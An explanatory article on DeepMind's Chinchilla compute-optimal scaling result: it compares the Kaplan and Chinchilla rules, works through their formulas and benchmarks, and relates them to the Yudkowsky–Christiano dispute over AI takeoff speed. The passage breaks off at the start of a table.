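# The Chinchilla scaling result and the dispute over AI takeoff speed

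## The dispute over AI takeoff and the scaling rule in use before 2022

The Chinchilla scaling result is a finding about how to train large language models, the systems that learn to write by predicting text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind published it in March 2022 in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They concluded that the largest models of the time had too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on. They supported this with Chinchilla, which outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher at a quarter of its size and with the same amount of training compute.

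The Chinchilla result reached the AI safety community a few months after two of its well-known researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, had published a long exchange on whether AI would gain power steadily or in a jump. They disagreed partly about how often someone finds a large improvement that all the leading laboratories have missed. Chinchilla looked like such an improvement, and people drew opposite lessons from it. Testing those lessons requires knowing what each man had said before the result came out and what rule laboratories followed when deciding how large to make a model.

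### The takeoff question from 2008 to 2021

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People disagree about how fast and how smooth it will be. This question is separate from timelines, which are forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. A person can consistently expect advanced AI to arrive late and take off suddenly, or to arrive soon and take off gradually.

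In 2008, Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated AI takeoff with the economist Robin Hanson in a series of blog posts. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to redesign itself could go from unimpressive to overwhelming in very little time, and that a single project might reach that point alone. Others in the debate adopted his word for such an event, "foom". Hanson expected AI to advance as economies do, through many separate innovations, most of them useful in only one domain, which rival teams would copy or trade before any team pulled far ahead. Yudkowsky's position is a form of the discontinuity account, the view that a new insight or threshold can cause a sudden large jump that earlier trends do not predict.

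In his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, stated the opposing, gradualist view more precisely. On this view, AI capability grows continuously and fairly predictably, and weaker systems transform the world before the strongest ones exist. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Even this would be much faster than current growth, since doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, and Christiano took the current rate to be 3 or 4%. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. In his view, anyone who could raise the money for the final system could have made enormous profits six months earlier by spending half as much.

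Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) is a chat transcript from that September in which Yudkowsky answers Christiano's essay passage by passage and the two then argue directly. Yudkowsky granted that precursors always exist but denied that their effects scale with their resemblance to the final product. He pointed out that no cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas handled a tenth of its transactions a year earlier, and that chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but nothing like a tenth of the human impact. Christiano's essay had an answer to the chimpanzee example, which was that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers will be trying to make AI useful at every step. Yudkowsky's other model was the nuclear pile, in which a small change in neutron multiplication can reverse the outcome without any jump in the underlying physics. If each generation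 of fissions produces 0.999 times the neutrons of the one before, the reaction shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 over ten thousand generations; at 1.001, it grows by about the same factor.

### What each man expected of new methods

In the transcript by Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano forecast that a model "gets better and more useful with each doubling" of scale, or with each year of research, in a fairly smooth way. He applied this to Codex, OpenAI's new code-writing model, which he thought was not yet useful. He guessed that its value would quickly reach some starting level below $10 million a year, and he expected it to double annually from there.

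In the exchange most relevant to Chinchilla, Christiano asked Yudkowsky for an example of a prototype that had gone straight from doing nothing to doing something that mattered. Yudkowsky offered "an AI system that only starts working after somebody tells you about batch normalization". Batch normalization rescales the signals inside a network during training, and some networks fail to learn without it. Christiano agreed that this "will happen all the time for individual AI projects but not for sota", the state of the art. He argued that "the projects at sota have picked the low hanging fruit", which leaves few giant wins to find.

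Christiano put the same idea in terms of money. He would be surprised if research spending produced something worth far more than it cost, but not if the return was tenfold in a case chosen because it had worked well. He also allowed that a new competitor improving at a faster rate could bring a giant win. He explained the jump made by AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated the world's best Go players, by the arrival of a large laboratory in a field where individual programmers had set the state of the art. Even that jump, he thought, was equal to only a few years of ordinary progress.

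Yudkowsky and Christiano also touched on scaling curves, which plot a model's error against its size. Christiano asked whether such curves would look distinctive once AI reached the "real core of generality" that Yudkowsky believed in. Yudkowsky asked in return whether the curves had jumped when researchers added transformers, the 2017 network design that underlies GPT-3 and its successors. Christiano didn't think they really had. He said transformers helped significantly, but "it's just not a huge jump relative to continuing to scale up model sizes". He admitted that he had only one good graph in mind, so this was partly a prediction. Earlier he had proposed measuring progress in general by how fast the compute needed for a fixed task falls as methods improve. Yudkowsky replied that this would be cool to measure but not obviously relevant to anything important.

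Yudkowsky argued that the size of an insight is a poor guide to the size of its effect. He said AlphaGo contained little innovation relative to earlier AI but still broke the trend in Go performance. Evolution got from something like a chimpanzee to humans without adding many genes, and he inferred from this that the space of possible designs has places where "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side".

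Yudkowsky thought that even a crowded field could contain neglected lines of research. Borrowing a term from the investor Peter Thiel, he described Christiano's forecast as a world without "secrets", meaning knowable facts about which line of research will succeed that most of the field has failed to notice. In that world, nobody could spend $1 billion on the key path to advanced AI before somebody else had spent $100 million on it. He argued that, historically, technological advances very often occur in "places where investment wasn't dense enough to guarantee overlap". Companies were putting billions into better software while DeepMind built AlphaGo, yet no other team of similar size and hardware was attempting to build such a program. Whether a field counts as crowded therefore depends on how narrowly it is defined, and research on how best to divide a training budget could be classed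 as either crowded or neglected.

Yudkowsky expected world GDP to stay on its usual path until the world ended abruptly, because regulation and slow adoption would keep weaker AI from reshaping the economy first. If so, GDP trends would give no warning. He also doubted that anyone could draw a meaningful curve for AI progress itself, asking, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?"

These statements make Christiano's view easier to test against later evidence than Yudkowsky's. Christiano made a claim about what leading projects would and would not leave undiscovered, so it would count against him if they had all overlooked a cheap change of method worth many times their compute. Yudkowsky's account allows such surprises but does not require one at any particular date. He granted in the 2021 transcript that the decisive technology might produce no big jump on existing tasks, and that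 he would have no right to feel very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two. Christiano complained that a person who claims vindication from events must be able to say beforehand what he expects. The complaint is fair, and it limits how much any single surprise can support the discontinuity account.

### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI drew the best-known scaling curves of the period, which relate four quantities. They thanked Christiano, among others, for discussion and feedback.

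A model's size, N, is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Training adjusts them using text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; the corpus that Kaplan and colleagues used has about 1.4 tokens per word. D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss, L, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability assigned to the actual next token. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical p of e⁻², or about 14%. A lower loss is better, but no model can reach zero because text is never entirely predictable.

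Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. To process one token the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, a further 4N. The total is 6N operations per token, and so for the whole of training:

C ≈ 6ND

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3 four months after the scaling paper. The model has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula puts its training compute at 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10²³ for the same model, so the approximation is good. Researchers often quote such totals in petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations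 per second for one day, and GPT-3 took about 3,640 of them.

Since C fixes only the product of N and D, the same compute can train models of many different sizes. GPT-3's compute could also have trained a model with 350 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens, or one with 87.5 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. The compute-optimal split is the one that gives the lowest loss.

### The Kaplan rule and the 300-billion-token convention

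A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from parameters, tokens or compute. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (leaving out of the count those that encode the vocabulary and the positions of words) on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell as a power law in each quantity, as long as shortage of the others did not hold it back. For model size the fit was

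L(N) = (N꜀ / N)^0.076

where N꜀ is a constant. Each doubling of N therefore multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. The exponent for data was 0.095, and for compute, optimally spent, 0.050, so that ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. On logarithmic axes such laws are straight lines, and some of these ran straight for more than seven orders of magnitude. Few findings suit the gradualist account better.

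Kaplan and colleagues also found that larger models need fewer tokens to reach a given loss, so training a small model until it stops improving wastes compute. Their fit implied that it is more efficient to train a large model and stop while its loss is still about 10% above the level where it would eventually settle. They compared this with training to within 2% of that level, which they took to be usual practice, and predicted that a model 2.7 times larger would reach the same loss with 65% less compute. By Christiano's measure, using a larger model and stopping earlier would alone give a compute multiplier of almost three, meaning that the old method needs almost three times as much compute to reach the same loss.

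As budgets grow, the optimal size and the optimal amount of data grow at very different rates:

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

This is the Kaplan rule. With ten times more compute, the model should be 10^0.73 ≈ 5.4 times larger and be trained on 10^0.27 ≈ 1.9 times more tokens. The original paper rounds these to 5 and 2, while Hoffmann and colleagues give 5.5 and 1.8. With a thousand times more compute, the model grows about 155-fold and the data only about 6.5-fold. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data."

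Brown and colleagues cited this analysis as their reason for training much larger models on many fewer tokens than was typical. They built GPT-3 in eight sizes, the smallest with 125 million parameters, and trained each on 300 billion tokens. Their corpora held about 499 billion tokens, so a shortage of data did not determine that figure. Training covered less than half of the filtered web crawl but went through Wikipedia more than three times. They also followed the Kaplan rule only loosely. Taken literally, the constants in the 2020 fit imply that GPT-3's compute should have gone to a model of 300 to 500 billion parameters, depending on a correction for how many tokens the model processes between adjustments, and to fewer than 200 billion tokens, so GPT-3 was rather small by that rule and its training rather long.

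Other laboratories then followed both the rule and GPT-3's setup, according to Hoffmann and colleagues, who list the model sizes and token counts below. The last two columns are calculated from those figures.

| Model | Laboratory | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (6ND, FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 | 1.4 × 10²³ |
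| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ |

The LaMDA row is doubtful, since *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* gives that model 674 billion tokens, which would make it an exception to the pattern in the other rows. From GPT-3 to Megatron-Turing NLG, compute rose about 2.7-fold and parameters threefold, while tokens fell slightly. For the same increase in compute, the Kaplan rule, applied from GPT-3, would have given roughly 365 billion parameters and 390 billion tokens. The laboratories therefore put even more of the added compute into size than the rule prescribed. The rule gave data less weight than size, but in practice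 they treated the amount of data as fixed.

Kaplan and colleagues warned in their 2020 paper against pushing the rule too far. If data grows as slowly as the rule prescribes, their law for data allows the loss to fall only as about C^−0.03, where C is compute, while their law for compute predicts that it falls as C^−0.05. The predicted loss would eventually drop below the minimum that the data allows, which is impossible. They estimated that this would happen at around 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, uncertain by a factor of ten either way, and expected their laws to fail at or before that point. They described it as many orders of magnitude away, but training GPT-3 that same year took more than a third of that compute, and training Megatron-Turing NLG took about 9,900 petaflop/s-days by the 6ND formula.

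People outside the laboratories also saw the curves as a reason to build larger models. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, in the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), concluded from GPT-3 that "it would be both possible and useful to head to trillions of parameters". He found it striking that scaling was so predictable, and odd that the standard benchmark scores gave so little hint of what the model could do, such as picking up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Kaplan and colleagues had cautioned that a smooth fall in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in capability. Because the takeoff dispute is about capability, a straight line in loss supports the gradualist account less than it first appears to. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky similarly said that one could look at the step up from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and see a whole lot of things click at once.

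## How DeepMind measured the best split between model size and data

DeepMind announced Gopher in December 2021, less than four months before the Chinchilla paper. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) described it as the largest of six models, the smallest of which had 44 million parameters. They trained each model on 300 billion tokens, less than 13% of MassiveText, their collection of about 2.35 trillion tokens of web pages, books, news and code. Hoffmann and colleagues, many of whom had also worked on Gopher, then asked whether a different split between parameters and tokens would have produced a better model from the same compute.

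### The question and the training runs

A laboratory usually knows its compute budget before training starts, because it knows how many chips it has and for how long. At the largest scale it can typically afford only one run, so it must choose the model's size and the number of tokens in advance. The problem is to

minimise L(N, D) subject to FLOP(N, D) = C

where L is the loss at the end of training. The solution is a pair of functions, N_opt(C) and D_opt(C), which give the best size and the best number of tokens for any budget. No theory supplies L(N, D) for real text, so Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it from small models and extrapolated.

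DeepMind trained more than 400 models, from under 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and over 400 billion tokens. Each run used fewer tokens than the corpus contains, so a model rarely trained on the same text twice. Its loss on the training text is therefore a fair estimate of its loss on new text.

Many of the runs repeat the same model size with a different learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues lowered it tenfold over each run, along a cosine curve, and the small steps at the end improve a model considerably. If the schedule is much longer than the actual training, the rate never drops far enough. They found that the final loss is clearly worse when the schedule is more than 25% longer than the training. Finding out what a given model can achieve with 20 billion tokens therefore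 requires a run whose schedule ends at about 20 billion tokens, not a loss reading from partway through a longer run.

They used three methods to get from these runs to an optimal split.

### The envelope of the training curves

For the envelope method, Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters. They trained each size four times, with the longest schedule 16 times the length of the shortest. Each run produces a curve of loss against compute used so far. When all the curves are on one chart, their lower edge, or envelope, shows the lowest loss any run reached for each amount of compute.

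At each of 1,500 compute levels, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, DeepMind noted which model had the lowest loss and how many tokens it had processed. All of these points came from the last 15% of a run, which confirms how much the learning-rate schedule matters. Power laws fitted to the points gave N ∝ C^0.50 and D ∝ C^0.50, where N is the optimal number of parameters, D is the optimal number of training tokens and C is compute. For Gopher's budget, which DeepMind puts at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the fit predicts an optimum of 67 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens.

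Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their prediction against the Kaplan rule at a budget of 10²¹ FLOP. The Kaplan rule gives an optimal size of 4.68 billion parameters, and the envelope method gives 2.86 billion. They trained models of 4.74 and 2.80 billion parameters with the same batch size, peak learning rate and ratio of depth to width. By the 6ND formula, the budget allows about 35 billion tokens for the larger model and 60 billion for the smaller. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

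### IsoFLOP curves at nine compute budgets

The isoFLOP method asks the question more directly. Hoffmann and colleagues fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and for each one trained models of many sizes, giving every model exactly as many tokens as the budget allowed. They then plotted final loss against model size, one curve per budget. ("Iso" means equal, since all the points on a curve cost the same.)

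Every curve has the shape of a valley. At the left end the models are too small to capture the patterns in the text, however long they train. At the right end they are large but stop training after too few tokens. The optimum is at the bottom, and it will usually fall between two of the sizes that were tried. To locate it, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a parabola to each curve:

L = p(log N)² + q(log N) + r

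The lowest point of this parabola is at log N = −q/(2p). Each of the nine budgets yields one optimal size, and the slope of a straight line through these sizes on logarithmic axes is the exponent. This gave N ∝ C^0.49 and D ∝ C^0.51, with an optimum of 63 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens for Gopher's budget. The exponents changed little on other text. Four such curves gave 0.50 for both N and D on C4, a public collection of web pages, and 0.53 for N and 0.47 for D on computer code from GitHub.

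A parabola is only an approximation. Any smooth curve resembles one near its minimum, but further out the two sides may rise at different rates, which pulls the fitted minimum away from the real one. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, calculated this error for Chinchilla's published loss formula. If the tested models range from half to twice the optimal size, the error is 0.3%, and if they range from a sixteenth to sixteen times the optimal size, it is about 4%. The error is the same at every budget, so it shifts the line without changing its slope. The slope does change if the tested sizes are off-centre by an amount that grows with the budget, and Czech and colleagues saw signs of this in the published Chinchilla curves. Laboratories still use the method widely, and Czech and colleagues found it in work from Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon, among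 others.

The isoFLOP experiments were also small, with the largest of the nine compute budgets at about half a percent of what DeepMind used to train Gopher. Any company that could train a model of Gopher's size could have done such runs, which is relevant to Christiano's expectation that leading projects leave few cheap improvements unfound.

### A formula for the loss

For the parametric method, Hoffmann and colleagues assumed a shape for the loss and fitted its constants to the final losses from both sets of experiments:

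L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor that knows the true probability of every possible next token. It should equal the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that no model can remove. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, even with perfect training. B/D^β is the further loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. As N and D grow without limit, the last two terms vanish and the loss approaches E.

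The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the second term by 2^−0.34, or 0.79, and doubling the tokens multiplies the third by 0.82. The exponents α and β are much larger than the 0.076 and 0.095 that Kaplan and colleagues found for parameters and data, partly because α and β apply only to the loss above E, whereas in the 2020 laws the whole loss falls towards zero.

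The best split follows from the formula with some calculus. Since C ≈ 6ND, the number of tokens is D = C/(6N), and the loss becomes a function of N alone:

L(N) = E + A·N^−α + B·(6N/C)^β

At the minimum the derivative with respect to N is zero. Multiplying that derivative by N and substituting D back in gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The left side is the reduction in loss from a small percentage increase in parameters. The right side is the increase in loss from cutting the tokens by the same percentage. At the optimum the two are equal, so no exchange of one for the other can help. Solving for N and D gives

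N_opt = G·(C/6)^a and D_opt = (1/G)·(C/6)^b

with a = β/(α + β), b = α/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β)).

The exponents a and b depend only on α and β. If α and β are equal, the optimal numbers of parameters and tokens both grow as the square root of compute. If α is larger, as in the published fit, the loss due to limited parameters falls faster as the model grows than the loss due to limited data falls as the dataset grows, so more of any new compute should go into data. The fit gave a = 0.46 for parameters and b = 0.54 for tokens.

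### Working out the split for Gopher's budget

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered more precise exponents, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, from the 2022 paper's source files. With these, a reader can apply the formula to Gopher's budget by hand.

C/6 = 5.76 × 10²³ / 6 = 9.6 × 10²²

a = 0.2849 / (0.3392 + 0.2849) = 0.4565

G = (0.3392 × 406.4 / (0.2849 × 410.7))^(1/0.6241) = 1.178^1.602 ≈ 1.30

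N_opt = 1.30 × (9.6 × 10²²)^0.4565 ≈ 1.30 × 3.10 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 40 billion

D_opt = 9.6 × 10²² / (4.0 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 2.4 trillion

This matches the 40 billion parameters that Hoffmann and colleagues report for the parametric method. The calculation is sensitive to rounding, since the published values of 0.34 and 0.28 would give about 32 billion.

The other two methods put the optimum at 63 to 67 billion parameters. Most people now remember their answer as a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which makes the arithmetic much shorter. If D = 20N, then C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², and so

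N = √(C/120) = √(4.8 × 10²¹) ≈ 69 billion

with 1.4 trillion tokens. This is almost exactly the model that DeepMind built. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the ratio is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. It takes no account of what the model will cost to run afterwards.

The parametric formula also gives the increase in loss when a model is the wrong size for its compute budget. For a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, the unrounded constants give an optimal size of 2.2 billion parameters and a loss of 2.295. A model half or twice that size has a loss of about 2.31, and about 16% more compute would close that gap. At four times the optimal size, the loss is 2.35. Missing the optimum by a factor of two therefore raises the loss only slightly, but larger errors raise it quickly.

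### What the three methods prescribe

The table shows the exponents from each method and the recommended growth, calculated from those exponents, for a tenfold increase in compute.

| Method | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens | Parameters grow by | Tokens grow by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope of training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| IsoFLOP curves | 0.49 | 0.51 | 3.1 times | 3.2 times |
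| Parametric formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 2.9 times | 3.5 times |
| Kaplan rule | 0.73 | 0.27 | 5.4 times | 1.9 times |

Hoffmann and colleagues refitted each method 100 times on random samples containing 80% of the data to see how much chance could have affected these numbers. The isoFLOP estimates varied most, but the middle 80% of its estimates for the parameter exponent lay between 0.462 and 0.534, well below the Kaplan exponent of 0.73.

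By all three methods, parameters and tokens should grow at similar rates, which is the Chinchilla rule, but the methods differ more on the actual quantities. Small differences in an exponent produce large gaps over many orders of magnitude, as the projections for larger models show. The compute figures below come from the envelope method.

| Parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Gopher's compute | Tokens, envelope | Tokens, isoFLOP | Tokens, formula |
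|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 1.23 × 10²² | 1/46 | 205 billion | 220 billion | 410 billion |
| 67 billion | 5.76 × 10²³ | 1 | 1.5 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 4.1 trillion |
| 175 billion | 3.85 × 10²⁴ | 6.7 | 3.7 trillion | 4.3 trillion | 12.0 trillion |
| 280 billion | 9.90 × 10²⁴ | 17.2 | 5.9 trillion | 7.1 trillion | 20.1 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 221 | 21.2 trillion | 26.5 trillion | 94.1 trillion |

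A compute-optimal model of GPT-3's size, 175 billion parameters, would need 3.7 trillion tokens by the envelope method. Training it would take about 12 times the tokens and compute that OpenAI used for GPT-3. (The paper's text gives slightly higher figures than its table, 4.2 trillion tokens and 4.41 × 10²⁴ FLOP.) Trillion-parameter models had looked like the natural next step under the Kaplan rule, but under the new rule a compute-optimal one would need 221 times Gopher's compute and 21 trillion tokens, nine times the size of MassiveText. The compute required rises with the square of the model's size because tokens must grow along with parameters.

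At a trillion parameters, the parametric formula gives a token count more than four times that of the envelope method. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the formula's smaller optimal models to a slight curvature in the data, to which the fit gave extra weight, but Besiroglu and colleagues later traced the disagreement to an error in the fitting procedure. The curvature also appears in the envelope data, where fits to the largest models give a smaller optimal size than fits to the smallest ones. A straight line through all the data may therefore still overstate the best model size for a very large compute budget.

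None of the five large models that preceded Chinchilla came near 20 tokens per parameter. Even LaMDA would reach only 5.6 with the 768 billion tokens that Hoffmann and colleagues listed for it in the conference version of their paper. PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that Google released just after Chinchilla, had only 1.4. *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), a summary on DeepMind's website, estimated that PaLM's compute would have been better used to train a 140-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens.

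### Chinchilla against Gopher

All of these estimates are extrapolations, because Gopher's budget is 192 times the largest budget in the isoFLOP experiments, and a trend may not hold over that range. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore built the model that their analysis recommended, Chinchilla. The three methods put the optimum between 40 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers chose 70 billion, citing dataset size and computational efficiency, and trained the model on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla has 80 layers, the same as Gopher, but each is half as wide. The number of parameters in a layer grows roughly with the square of its width, so each layer has about a quarter as many parameters as one of Gopher's.

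DeepMind says Gopher and Chinchilla used the same compute, but by the 6ND formula Gopher took 5.04 × 10²³ FLOP and Chinchilla 5.88 × 10²³, or 17% more. The difference matters little, because by the compute law of Kaplan and colleagues, 17% more compute lowers the loss by less than 1%.

Chinchilla did better on nearly every test.

| Test | What it measures | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
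| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench | 62 varied language and reasoning tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h | Reading comprehension, high-school level | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Natural Questions, five examples given | Factual questions answered from memory | 24.5% | 31.5% |
| LAMBADA | Predicting the last word of a passage | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| HellaSwag | Common-sense choice of how a text continues | 79.2% | 80.8% |
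| PIQA | Common sense about physical objects | 81.8% | 81.8% |

Chinchilla's gains were large on exams, reading and factual recall but small on common sense. It also beat Megatron-Turing NLG, which has more than seven times as many parameters, on LAMBADA and on every common-sense test that both were scored on except PIQA, where the larger model led by 0.2 points.

The Pile, a public collection of texts from many sources, allows a more direct comparison of the two models' loss. Loss is measured here in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions. Lower is better, and models that split text into tokens differently can be compared fairly. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on all 19 parts of the Pile that Hoffmann and colleagues report. The improvement ranged from 2.7% on mathematics problems to 16% on old books from Project Gutenberg,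 with a median of about 4%. Jurassic-1 did better than Chinchilla on the mathematics problems and on a set of technical chat logs.

Gopher outscored Chinchilla on eight of the 119 tasks in MMLU and BIG-bench. In MMLU these were college mathematics (37.0% against 32.0%), econometrics (43.0% against 38.6%), moral scenarios (40.2% against 36.5%) and formal logic (35.7% against 33.3%). In BIG-bench, Gopher was well ahead at detecting dark humour (83.1% against 66.2%) and on "crash blossoms", headlines with an unintended second reading (63.6% against 47.6%), and also led on mathematical induction and logical arguments. Half of the eight involve mathematics or formal logic, but this is thin evidence that a smaller model is worse at reasoning. Chinchilla beat Gopher by six points in abstract algebra and eight in high-school mathematics, and on the four MMLU subjects where it lost, neither model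 scored far above the 25% expected from guessing.

Because Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters, it also needs only about a quarter of the compute to generate each token and a quarter of the memory to hold its parameters. These reductions apply whenever the model is used, and they would have been worthwhile even if the two models had scored the same.

### Other differences between the two models

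DeepMind also changed its training method between Gopher and Chinchilla. It trained Gopher with Adam, a standard algorithm for adjusting parameters, and Chinchilla with a variant called AdamW. It also kept a higher-precision copy of Chinchilla's parameters during training. It had stored Gopher's parameters only in a 16-bit format, and Rae and colleagues reported that their method of compensating for the lost precision did not fully work. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the changes on small models. With both changes, a 680-million-parameter model clearly outperformed the same model trained in Gopher's way, and AdamW alone also improved models of 417 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Some of Chinchilla's advantage must come from these changes, but how much is unknown because nobody retrained a 280-billion-parameter model with them.

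The tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, also changed slightly. About 94% of its vocabulary stayed the same, but it no longer standardised unusual characters, which Hoffmann and colleagues say particularly helps with mathematics and chemistry. They also adjusted the mix of data, raising the share of books from 27% to 30% and of code from 3% to 4%, and cutting DeepMind's own web collection from 48% to 45% and Wikipedia from 2% to 1%. It is hard to see how such small changes could produce a ten-point gain on BIG-bench.

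Test leakage is a more serious concern. A model predicts a test passage unusually well if the passage was in its training data, and training on more than four times as much text makes that more likely. Rae and colleagues had removed documents that overlapped heavily with the test sets, but such filters miss some copies. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore advised caution about the Pile and similar measures of text prediction, and gave more weight to MMLU, BIG-bench, and the tests of factual recall and common sense, where they considered leakage less likely. The results on the Pile give some reason for this caution, since the largest gains were on Gutenberg books, European Parliament proceedings and GitHub code, all of which exist online in many copies.

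The comparison with Gopher is only part of the evidence for the Chinchilla rule. In the comparison at 10²¹ FLOP, which held the main training settings equal, the smaller model still did better, and the isoFLOP curves show a clear minimum in loss at every budget. The full-scale test suggests that the trend continues at nearly 200 times the compute. However, it compared only one run of each model, with no sizes between them and none smaller than Chinchilla. It supports the claim that Gopher was much too large for its budget, but it doesn't show whether 70 billion parameters was the best size, because DeepMind did not train the 40-billion-parameter model that the parametric formula recommended.

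## Why the earlier rule differed and how well the new one has held up

The Kaplan and Chinchilla rules lead to very different recommendations, although both teams had trained transformers on large collections of text and looked for the lowest loss at each level of compute. Until someone explained why the Kaplan team got an exponent of 0.73 and the Chinchilla team got 0.50, nobody could be sure that the newer figure didn't contain a similar mistake.

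### DeepMind's explanation

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between the two rules to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule, which lowered the learning rate over about 131 billion tokens, and had treated the losses partway through as the results of shorter runs. This makes short runs look worse than they should, because the learning rate has barely begun to fall when they stop. If the estimated optimal number of tokens is therefore too high for small budgets, it will seem to grow too slowly as budgets rise.

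Porian, Wortsman and colleagues pointed out a gap in this argument in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). DeepMind had shown that a badly matched schedule raises the loss, but not that it changes the best split between parameters and tokens. Porian and colleagues knew of no other published explanation for why the two rules differed, and they found DeepMind's explanation repeated in later papers and in a post about Chinchilla on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write.

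### Leaving out part of the model

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the gap to the way Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. A language model contains an embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this table out of N, while DeepMind included it. The table is a tiny part of a large model but most of a very small one. From DeepMind's list of model shapes, Pearce and Song estimated that

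total parameters ≈ N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N excludes the embedding table. A model with 1 million parameters by the Kaplan count has about 5.7 million in all, while one with 1 billion has about 1.05 billion. The Kaplan experiments covered both extremes.

This omission exaggerates how fast models should grow. Between those two models, N rises 1,000-fold but total parameters rise only about 180-fold. If tokens should grow in step with total parameters, anyone looking only at N will conclude that models should grow much faster than data. The omission also makes smaller models trained on more tokens look better at small compute budgets, because going from 1 million to 2 million counted parameters doubles the apparent compute per token but makes the whole model only 39% larger. This bias shrinks as models grow, so the best size appears to rise steeply with the budget.

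To test this, Pearce and Song used DeepMind's loss formula to simulate training curves for 20 models in the Kaplan size range. When they measured those curves with the Kaplan count, the exponent for parameters was 0.74 with DeepMind's published constants and 0.78 with corrected ones. They then trained five real models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

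They also tested DeepMind's explanation on these models. The exponent was 0.46 with one schedule for each model size, and 0.49 with six schedules of different lengths for each size, as DeepMind recommended. It rose slightly, but it should have fallen if DeepMind's explanation were right.

### Removing the causes one at a time

Porian and colleagues worked at about a thousand times the compute of Pearce and Song. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two collections of web text, and analysed more than 900 runs. They began by copying the main features of the Kaplan setup and then corrected them one at a time. They first aimed to reproduce an exponent of 0.88, which Kaplan and colleagues had measured before adjusting for batch size lowered it to 0.73.

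| Setup, with each correction added to those above unless noted | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Optimal tokens per parameter across budgets, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
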